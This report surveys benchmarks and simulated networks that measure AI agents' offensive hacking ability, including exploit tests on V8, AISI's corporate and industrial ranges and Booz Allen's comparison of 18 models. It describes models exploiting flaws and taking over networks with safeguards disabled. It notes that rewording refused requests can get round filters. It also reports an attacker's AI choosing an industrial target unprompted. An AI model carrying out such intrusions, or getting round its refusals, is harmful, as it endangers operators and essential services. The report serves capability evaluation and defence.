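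The stages also show defenders which barrier is working. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 stopped at the sandbox, and GPT-5.5 nearly always did. Lee and Brumley doubt that the models simply ran out of time, because the number of turns left varied widely among failed runs.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics of Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of benchmarks yet caused no catastrophe when it was released. The two models were also level on AISI's expert puzzles. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 did so on one at most, when it used OpenAI's own scaffold. Safety filters could account for some of that gap, since Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through ordinary public access. But ExploitGym's testers had the filters removed, and Mythos Preview still exploited 17 V8 flaws with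 the browser defences on, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It is more likely that the puzzles were too easy to show a real difference between the models.

A model that scores 12 out of 16 on a graded test has not necessarily done three-quarters of the work, because some stages take longer than others. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview could typically read and write memory inside the sandbox by turn 60, but could not run its own code until between turns 110 and 200. The checks are also specific to V8, so anyone who wanted similar stages for a hospital's database would have to design new ones.

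Lee and Brumley avoid AI judges because they consider them biased and inaccurate. On 58 runs labelled by human experts, however, one of ExploitGym's AI judges agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed on 56. But these judges had the simpler task of deciding whether an exploit that clearly worked had used the right flaw.

### From zero to a perfect score

When Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, no publicly available model could exploit any of the 41 flaws in the main test to run its own code. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% when run without its production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for hacking, scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI doesn't specify which ExploitBench measure these percentages use, so they are only roughly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. Still, the test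 can no longer measure improvement beyond GPT-6 Astra, because a model twice as good at exploiting V8 would also score 100%.

OpenAI was concerned that models might have been trained on data that included these old flaws, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On these, Astra ran its own code 39.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Sol reached 11.5% with looser limits, so its 5.5% partly reflects the cap on turns. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

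Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on the new set, which is a different and probably harder test. Some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's rules, and the targets include official releases of Chrome as well as the engine alone. The fall therefore does not mean that Astra had memorised the other 61%. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Both scores are well above Mythos Preview's 17%, but OpenAI had removed the time limit, while the earlier run stopped after two hours.

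The same model scored 100%, 42% and 39% on three tests of turning known flaws into exploits. The 100% score is the least informative because it sets no upper limit on the model's ability. To support its rating of Astra as "Critical", its highest level of concern about hacking, OpenAI also cites work by human experts on harder targets.

Attackers may soon have models with similar abilities and no safety filters. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, an open-weight model would match Astra between January and April 2027.

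### A whole program and no hints

An attacker with no description of a flaw has to find it first. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 920 past flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 139 open-source projects by feeding the programs odd inputs. A typical project has about 613,000 lines of code, and a typical repair changes seven of them.

In the full version of the test, the agent gets the code and the tools to build the program. It has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and repair the code so that the crash stops and the project's own tests still pass. The agent is not supposed to get a description of the flaw, though the paper's account of a typical successful run begins with the agent reading one. In an easier version, the agent starts with a triggering input and a crash report, and only has to repair the code.

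The table gives success rates with a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task, except in the last row, which has no spending cap.

| Model | Repair only | Found a flaw | Found and repaired a flaw | Repair also fixed the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
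| Claude Opus 4.6, no cap | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that finding flaws is much harder for the agents than repairing them. This was true of every model they tested, but the gap was narrowing quickly. On a smaller set of 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, repaired 82.3% of the flaws when it was shown them and only 19.2% when it had to find them. GPT-5.4 found a flaw in two-thirds of its tasks, and when it did, it nearly always produced a repair that passed the checks.

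The last two columns differ more than one might expect. In about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes, the repair left the recorded flaw in place, usually because the agent had found another one. That is a good result for someone looking for new flaws, but the program's owner still has the recorded flaw.

Even a repair that passes may not be sound. A small share of the repairs only added a check where the program crashed and left the underlying fault in place, so Shi and colleagues recommend that people review repairs before use.

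The benchmark counts only flaws that a crash-detecting tool can catch, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. This excludes most logic errors and many web and login flaws. It can also miss serious browser flaws. Lee and Brumley found that one family of flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into faster code rarely produced crashes, even though Mythos Preview could exploit some of them.

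### Current software with no known flaw

CyberGym-E2E uses only flaws that somebody has already found, so there is always one for the agent to find. An attacker searching the latest version of a program can't be sure that it contains a flaw to find.

Companies often announce that an AI has found new flaws in important software. These finds are evidence of ability, but they're hard to compare. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the results depend on which system the researchers chose, how they set up the tools and how lucky they were. The faulty code may also never run when people use the program normally. Once a flaw has been disclosed, finding it is no longer a fair test.

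Irregular tests agents on a fixed set of 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each agent gets an objective that the testers can verify, such as running code on the target. The testers don't plant flaws in the targets. Depending on the challenge, the agent may have to find a new flaw or work out how to exploit a known one in a realistic set-up.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges (compared with 14% for Sol), 30% on medium ones (15%) and 39% on hard ones (17%). Neither model solved any at the top level, "elite". Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with developers and in a test that looks demanding. It ran this evaluation with OpenAI and praises OpenAI's commitment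 to testing in the same article.

The difficulty labels call for some caution because they are Irregular's predictions of how hard each challenge would be, and the models' results don't always match them. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. What human experts consider hard seems to differ somewhat from what is hard for these models. The zero at the elite level may therefore be a less reliable sign of the models' limits than it appears.

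The flaws Astra found during testing are at least as informative as the percentages. One zero-day, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it and access the data. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, although the testers had switched off a sandbox that an attacker would normally also have to escape.

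Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have chosen targets or guided the work in ways that a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. Without an account of what the experts did, readers can't easily tell how much of that result was due to the model.

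CatastropheBench is a simpler and harder test. An agent gets the source code for the latest version of a program that much of the internet depends on. Without internet access or hints, it must take control of a copy running on another machine. The seven current targets are Firefox, two databases (PostgreSQL and MySQL), three web servers (Apache httpd, nginx and Tomcat) and OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to machines remotely. The benchmark also includes 2010 and 2015 versions of six of these programs. For full marks, the exploit must work on a second copy that the agent has never seen, built on a different version of Linux.

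ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes the benchmark as a tripwire whose score is meant to stay at zero. The first success would itself be an emergency, because the agent would then hold a working exploit for software on a vast number of machines. ZeroPath reports that the score was zero in July 2026. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each had 19 runs, and neither broke into anything, not even the software versions from 2010. ZeroPath sells tools that find and fix flaws in code, so it gains if people worry about AI attackers, though this result is reassuring.

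That reassurance is limited. Nineteen runs allow only one attempt at each target (seven current programs and two sets of six old ones). A model with a one-in-ten chance of breaking into each target would still score zero about one time in seven. Opus 5 refused in ten of its runs, which left nine real attempts, and a model with the same one-in-ten chance would score zero on nine attempts almost two times in five. The test also predates Astra, which found a database flaw for Irregular that is very close to what CatastropheBench requires, so the July score of zero is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

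### Securing a program

Only BountyBench and CyberGym-E2E also ask the agent for repairs. The other tests end once it has broken something. Their scores are still some evidence about defence, because an AI that can find flaws can also help to remove them. Wang and colleagues note that defenders can use a working exploit to see which flaws are serious enough to fix first.

But an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender needs to find them all. If a program has five flaws and an agent has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, an attacker using the agent will find at least one flaw more than 99.9% of the time. A defender using the same agent will find all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

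A repair is also harder to check than an exploit. Retrieving a hidden string proves that an exploit works, but a repair that blocks one exploit might not stop a slightly different one, or might work only because it has disabled the feature. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that lets outsiders read files they shouldn't. An attacker needs only one faulty download function, but a defender has to find them all and keep downloads working, because that is the server's purpose.

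CWE-bench, from the company Collinear AI, tests this second job. Its 250 tasks cover 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The team inserted new flaws into real open-source projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the threats the system faces, but isn't told what is wrong, where, or how many places are faulty. It has an hour to find and repair the problem, and the repair counts only if it blocks all the testers' exploits and the program still works.

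Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in November 2026, succeeded in 67.1% of attempts and solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once in four tries. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6% at an average cost of four cents an attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5, so even an operator with little money could afford to run such checks regularly. Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

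Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 64% on CWE-bench, so an operator shouldn't assume that a model with a perfect exploit score could also secure the operator's software. In roughly a third of CWE-bench attempts, Astra left the program open to at least one of the testers' exploits, broke something that had worked before, or didn't get to do the job at all. The 36-point gap doesn't measure the difference between Astra's attacking and defending skill, because the two benchmarks use different programs and time limits, and CWE-bench counts a request blocked by a safety filter as a failure.

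The agents did worst on weaknesses in how a program handles outside requests and in how it checks who is logging in. On login weaknesses, the best agent succeeded 59.8% of the time and the average agent 46.5%. Change Healthcare's portal had a weakness of that general kind, but an agent that sees only the source code might be unable to notice it.

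## What do tests on simulated company networks show?

Exploiting one flaw is usually only part of an intrusion. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare got in with one login, then spent nine days inside the network before running their ransomware. In a cyber range, testers can give an AI agent a whole attack to carry out and let it work for hours or days.

A model can do well on short attack challenges and still fail at a longer attack on a simulated network. On the short network attack challenges that Irregular uses, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% and GPT-6 Astra had 100%. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none. The two tests differ in more than length, but length alone can turn a small gap between models on short tasks into a large gap on long ones.

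### Planning, persistence and recovery

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one. If a single failure ends the attempt, the agent finishes only 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 99% chance at each step, it would finish 72% of the time. If it instead has a 95% chance on each try but notices each failure and can retry once, its chance at each step rises to 99.75% and it finishes 92% of the time, so the retry helps more than cutting the failure rate to a fifth.

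In a real attack, however, later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that overlooks a password in the first hour may get stuck in the tenth, and it has to work out by itself that the earlier mistake is the cause. It also has to choose which machines are worth attacking, keep track of what it has collected, and abandon dead ends while continuing to try other routes. Single-flaw tasks test little of this, because they usually tell the agent which program to attack and end once it succeeds.

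Testers who built the route through the network themselves can list its steps in advance and count how many the agent completes. ExploitBench does the same for the steps within a single exploit.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from studying the network to taking it over completely. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens.

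Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs it finished. Its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. Sources differ on whether it did so in two or three of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the higher figure. It also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems. With only ten attempts per model, two and three successes are practically the same result, and even the rise from three to six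 could be partly due to luck.

Open-weight models did not get as far. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a full run cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the two Opus models. AISI gives these comparisons less weight than those from its short tasks because it has far fewer ranges.

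The step count also doesn't show why GLM-5.2 stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its plan during a long task. An attacker could probably solve the second problem more easily, since a scaffold can store notes and add the plan back into the model's prompt. A defender who assumed that GLM-5.2 couldn't do step 12 might therefore be wrong if an attacker used a better scaffold.

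The Last Ones is an easy target. AISI built in weaknesses for the agent to find. The network has no defensive software and no one monitoring it, and agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

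### A network with no planted route

Zero Energy was AISI's attempt at a harder test. The institute spent five months building it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separate domains, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines checks for malicious activity.

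AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test is meant to show whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in a network whose design has been through a security review. AISI did not plant a route to the goal. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

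An agent that fails The Last Ones has missed a route that exists, but if every agent had failed Zero Energy, there might have been no route to find. An agent that succeeds on Zero Energy has found a route that specialists overlooked. This doesn't show that AI beats human attackers, because the specialists were reviewing a design, which is a different job from attacking the finished network for days.

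Without a planned route, evaluators also have no list of steps against which to measure partial progress. The main result is all or nothing, so a score of zero doesn't show how close the model came.

Each agent started with no login details for the network, on a machine that could reach it. AISI gave the agent one objective, no hints and no internet access. To succeed, the agent had to produce the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account.

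| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run used 73 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on the much easier range in April.

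The range separates Sol, released in July, very sharply from GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It can't separate the two Astra models by success rate, because neither failed a completed run, but the newer one took a little over a third as long and cost about two-fifths as much.

AISI also reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Those ranges may not have required this, since an agent has less need to do original research when someone has planted a weakness for it to find. But Sol did far worse on the same network, so the new range alone can't explain the behaviour.

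AISI had forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "The models blew through them the first time we tested," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, as quoted in News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The test took five months to build and was solved on first use, so it gave operators little warning.

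### The setup error

The models began further inside the network than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI's review had missed the error. The models still had no passwords, but AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise", a tester's term for starting as if an attacker has already got in.

GPT-6.2 Astra's result of 12 out of 12 supports the conclusion that if an intruder has a connection to the inside of a network like this one, through a tricked employee or a forgotten server, the model can get from there to the research domain's administrator account. It is not evidence that the model could break into this company from the internet, because the models could go around the outer machines that were supposed to be the first barrier.

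The comparison between models is probably also valid. The fault was in the range's router, so Sol presumably had the same advantage but still failed.

The error also weakens the common complaint that ranges are too artificial. AISI and specialists from two other organisations worked on a small network for months, and it still had an unintended hole. A hospital that has added and replaced equipment for 20 years is likely to have several. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in its next version and test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

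### Safeguards switched off

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could use it to break into a real company's network.

The public safeguards block most but not all attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help. In OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol, so about one in 12 got through. A 15-hour intrusion would need many requests to get through, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse during that time. But a patient attacker can reword refused requests and try again, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the attacker would succeed.

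The test ran with safeguards off, so it is better evidence about attackers who use open-weight models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects such models to reach abilities like Astra's during 2027, so OpenAI's filters may protect an operator for less than a year.

### Nobody watching

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines. Neither range had *active defenders*, people or systems that watch for intrusions and respond as they happen. In a real company with a good security team, someone might notice an odd login, disconnect the machine and reset the password. The agent would lose hours of work, and the staff would be looking for it.

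With no defenders on the network, an agent can be slow and noisy without being stopped. It can try hundreds of actions that would each set off an alarm, and it can take 42 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models only an objective, with no instruction to stay hidden, so they may have been noisier than they needed to be. The runs therefore can't settle whether the models could have evaded a security team if they had tried.

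Irregular has some evidence on this point, and it favours defenders. On its short challenges in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra, the newer model, showed some ability to hide but was no better at it than Sol, although it was far better at breaking in. Zero Energy doesn't test hiding, so treating the jump from zero to 11 successes as a measure of overall danger would overestimate that danger.

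According to Diario TI, Haigh said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection only helps if defenders respond quickly enough. Many would not react in time. If an attack started at 6 p.m. on a Friday, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would end at about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and its fastest would end before midnight on Friday. A network whose only security specialist works office hours would in practice be as undefended during such an attack as the one AISI tested.

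AISI wrote in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Testers could approximate this without a full security team by recording when each run sets off its first alert and comparing that time with how fast real teams usually respond. If the first alert came 20 minutes into a 15-hour attack, a well-staffed bank might not need to worry much about the result.

### Missing protections and old updates

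AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps stored login secrets in a separate area so that an intruder who controls the rest of the machine can't easily take them. Credential Guard didn't work well on the simulated machines, which ran inside other simulated machines. A defence found on ordinary office computers may therefore be hard to include in a range that copies them.

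The loss could matter quite a lot. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had less than a third as many successes when the testers switched standard defences back on. Those were different defences on different software, so the same ratio can't be applied to Zero Energy, but the result is good reason not to assume that the models would have succeeded 12 times out of 12 on fully protected machines.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, but the systems ran with security updates from before September 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence about operators who install every update immediately, but better evidence about those who are a few months behind.

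### No cloud and no staff

The whole network ran on the fictional company's own machines. AISI notes that this is unusual, since most organisations rely on cloud services to check logins and watch for attacks. The test doesn't show whether a cloud provider's checks would stop an agent that can take over this network, or be easier for it to get past. The results apply better to operators that still run most systems on their own premises.

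Zero Energy also had no real users and no equipment left over from earlier decades, which probably made the network harder to attack. Real employees reuse passwords and click on malicious links, and companies have old servers like the one behind Change Healthcare's portal. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But a big company has far more machines, and the agent would have to find the important ones among thousands.

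The goal was also narrow, since the models only had to obtain one administrator's credential. They didn't have to find the valuable research, copy it out without being stopped, or shut the company down. An attacker with that credential could probably do much of this, but AISI didn't test it.

### A floor, but under what?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence of rapid progress since April. AISI thinks the models' real abilities are probably greater than what it measured. This is reasonable, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve on these runs, and a real attacker would have internet access.

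But some of the conditions made the task easier, above all the router error and the missing Windows protections. The floor therefore applies only to what the models can do on a similar network from a similar starting position, and is not a minimum success rate against real companies. The same models could score lower on a corrected version of Zero Energy.

The NCSC was more explicit about the limits. Haigh responded the same day in its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

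According to Help Net Security, he also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, a more worrying claim for most operators. This fits with his caveats, because a model that can't reliably defeat the best-defended organisations may still defeat many others. The claim rests on evidence from Zero Energy that the models can take over a fairly well-designed network that nobody is watching, and on the NCSC's experience that many real networks have worse security practices. The share of networks that are vulnerable depends on how British companies actually run their systems, which no range can show, however realistic it is.

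AISI also thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. The strongest evidence for this is the models' original research, because the rating concerns new attack strategies against protected targets. This target's level of protection is debatable, because Credential Guard was off and the router was misconfigured.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He said they should fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, know which systems face the internet and who owns them, and disconnect old systems they can't update or monitor. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new.

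### Eighteen models on another network

AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models later. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports results for 18 American and Chinese models on one network. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, also uses the report to urge the United States to build up AI for both attack and defence, work it could expect to be paid for, so the measurements deserve more trust than the recommendations. The forecast that most models will be able to carry out a whole attack within six months is the company's judgement rather than a finding.

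Each model controlled a real attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no additional scaffold. It tried the attack both with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen scored how far each model got through seven stages, from studying the network to taking control of it, and checked this against network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors. A model got no credit for reporting a takeover that the logs did not confirm.

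A separate score measures how well the model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code. The overall index is the average of the two scores. The table shows eight of the 18 models.

| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Furthest stage reached | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the network | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the network | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Moving between machines | 46 |
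| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of the network | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of the network | 37 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | Moving between machines | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | Moving between machines | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | Getting in | 17 |

Booz Allen's main finding is that only one of the 18 models can carry out a complete attack, but its table shows four models reaching the final stage. The discrepancy seems to be due to reliability. With a stolen login, Mythos took control of the network in every attempt, and it was the only model to do so from outside without one. The count of four may matter more to an operator worried about cheap, repeated attacks.

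The index can also mislead an operator who worries mainly about stolen passwords. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored higher than Grok-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the intrusion itself, but it ranks below both on the index because it was worse at finding software flaws. An attacker with a password may not need that skill.

Booz Allen found the same gap between planted and real flaws that AISI had in mind when it built Zero Energy. Models of every kind did nearly perfectly on a flaw the testers had planted in a small program. On a real flaw in a large software library, nine leading models scored zero, and only Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. The nearly perfect results on the planted flaw are hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's table, in which eight of the 18 models have a flaw-finding score of zero.

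Booz Allen calls its network "defended", but it describes using the intrusion sensors to check what the models did. Apparently, no one used the alerts to remove a model from the network. The test therefore has much the same gap as AISI's when it comes to active defenders.

The two organisations' results also conflict on particular models. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 sometimes finished the whole attack, while GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through. On Booz Allen's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as taking control, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version tuned for security work, did not. The tests used different model versions, scaffolds and starting access, so both results could be right. But a bank trying to learn which model poses the greater threat to its own network would get opposite answers from the two tests.

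The scaffold may matter more than either ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth in Booz Allen's table and got no further than entering the network. When the company gave Claude Sonnet a scaffold designed for attacks, the model rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen hasn't tested the Chinese and open-weight models with scaffolds built for them, and these are the models whose safeguards an attacker can most easily remove.

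## Do results carry over to industrial control systems?

On AISI's simulated company networks, an agent succeeds when it obtains an administrator's credential or takes over the network. An attacker who wanted to cut off a town's water would still have to reach the computers that run the pumps, work out what each one controls, and make the equipment do something harmful. Few public tests of AI include these last steps, and those that do vary widely in how much of the plant is real rather than simulated.

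### How industrial systems differ from office computers

In a waterworks, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, and a small, rugged computer called a *programmable logic controller* switches a pump on or off to keep the level steady. Staff watch and adjust the process through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software.

Industrial control equipment can stay in service for decades. In an April survey, Booz Allen (2026) asked what most hinders "zero trust" security in operational technology. Zero trust means checking every user and device, even those already inside the network. Respondents could pick two answers. The most common, at 56%, was old systems that can't support modern security controls, and 37% picked a shortage of staff who know both plant operations and cybersecurity.

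Industrial devices also use their own protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages. Many of these have no encryption and no way to check who sent a command, so anyone who can reach the controller may be able to give it orders. US agencies are tracking a group, which they believe is linked to Iran, that has attacked controllers in water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the group needs no exploit and uses the manufacturers' own configuration software. A model's score on ExploitGym would be weak evidence of whether it could help such a group.

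As that article's title suggests, the harder part is knowing which command would do damage. AI may already be supplying some of this knowledge. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attacker who knew almost nothing about operational technology. Without being prompted about industrial systems, the attacker's AI found one next to the office network, identified it as a valuable target and began working on a way in. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems. The case is therefore evidence that AI can recognise an industrial target, but not that it can operate one.

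Attackers can also feed a controller false sensor readings. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) warns that such manipulation can escape detection methods that look only at network traffic. The messages may look normal even though the temperature they report is wrong.

Many plants also have safety systems, such as protective relays that trip a circuit breaker when they sense an electrical fault. A safety system can stop an attack even after the attacker has taken over every computer involved, but attackers can target it too.

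Testing on a live plant is dangerous. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, whereas an office server that crashes during a test can usually be restarted. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, points out that even a failed attack could disrupt essential services. Testers therefore mostly work on copies of plant systems.

### What a simulation must reproduce

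Suppose a water tank holds 500 cubic metres and has 400 in it. The pump adds 300 an hour and the town uses 200. An agent takes over the controller and keeps the pump running.

If the simulation contains only computers, the agent succeeds as soon as the controller accepts the command. If it also models the water, the tank takes an hour to overflow, because it has room for 100 cubic metres and gains 100 an hour. During that hour, a separate float switch might cut the power to the pump. An operator might also see the level rising and turn the pump off by hand, unless the agent has falsified the display too. The computer-only test would give the agent the same score whether or not the town flooded.

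A result means little for a real site unless the simulation includes the site's physical process with realistic timing, any safety devices that work independently of the controllers, and the screens operators rely on. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that defenders have often concentrated on the controllers when the weak point was the systems through which staff see and manage the process. If the question is whether an outsider could cause damage, the simulation must also include the barriers between the office network and the plant.

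The devices themselves are hard to imitate in software. One solution is "hardware-in-the-loop" testing, in which engineers connect real controllers and relays to a simulated network. SimSpace's *Critical infrastructure AI cyber attacks* argues that this captures the quirks of real equipment. SimSpace sells cyber ranges, but the argument is sound, because a simulated controller has only the faults that somebody thought to put in. Even a real controller, though, will give misleading results about floods if it is connected to a badly modelled tank.

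Even a perfect copy of the machinery leaves out the staff who operate it. Locked Shields, a military cyber exercise, trains people to think like the operators of a power grid. Conway, quoted by SANS, describes its main lesson as "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". A waterworks whose staff can run the pumps by hand might keep supplying water after an agent has taken over every controller.

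### The Dragos contest of 2025

In an early result, an AI system called CAI finished in the top ten of Dragos's 2025 capture-the-flag contest on industrial security, according to Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025*. Alias Robotics makes CAI and supplied its language model, alias1, so the company is reporting on its own product.

In one account of the contest, Alias Robotics describes CAI as operating automatically alongside top security researchers. In another, it emphasises how CAI can speed up problem-solving and support human teams. These are different achievements, and a top-ten place doesn't show how much of the work people did.

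CAI's tasks included analysing network traffic from industrial systems, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. But a contestant can extract a hidden string from a recording of a pump's messages without being able to control the pump. As of late 2026, CAI's result is mainly of historical interest, because models have since attempted complete attacks on industrial systems.

### Cooling Tower

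AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent starts with access to the network and must get through ordinary office computers to reach the control system. Like The Last Ones, the range is small and has no defenders.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial control system test. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because the model got stuck in the office-computer part. GPT-5.5 also failed, and The Decoder reports that it too got stuck on the office steps rather than on the control system.

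These failures are therefore very weak evidence about industrial systems, because a model that never reaches the controllers could be very good or very bad at attacking them. An operator reassured by the zero result would be relying on the simulated office network being hard to get through, and the operator's own network might be easier.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that Anthropic had also given this version to its partners. Both versions had the same name, so "Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower" was true only of the earlier one.

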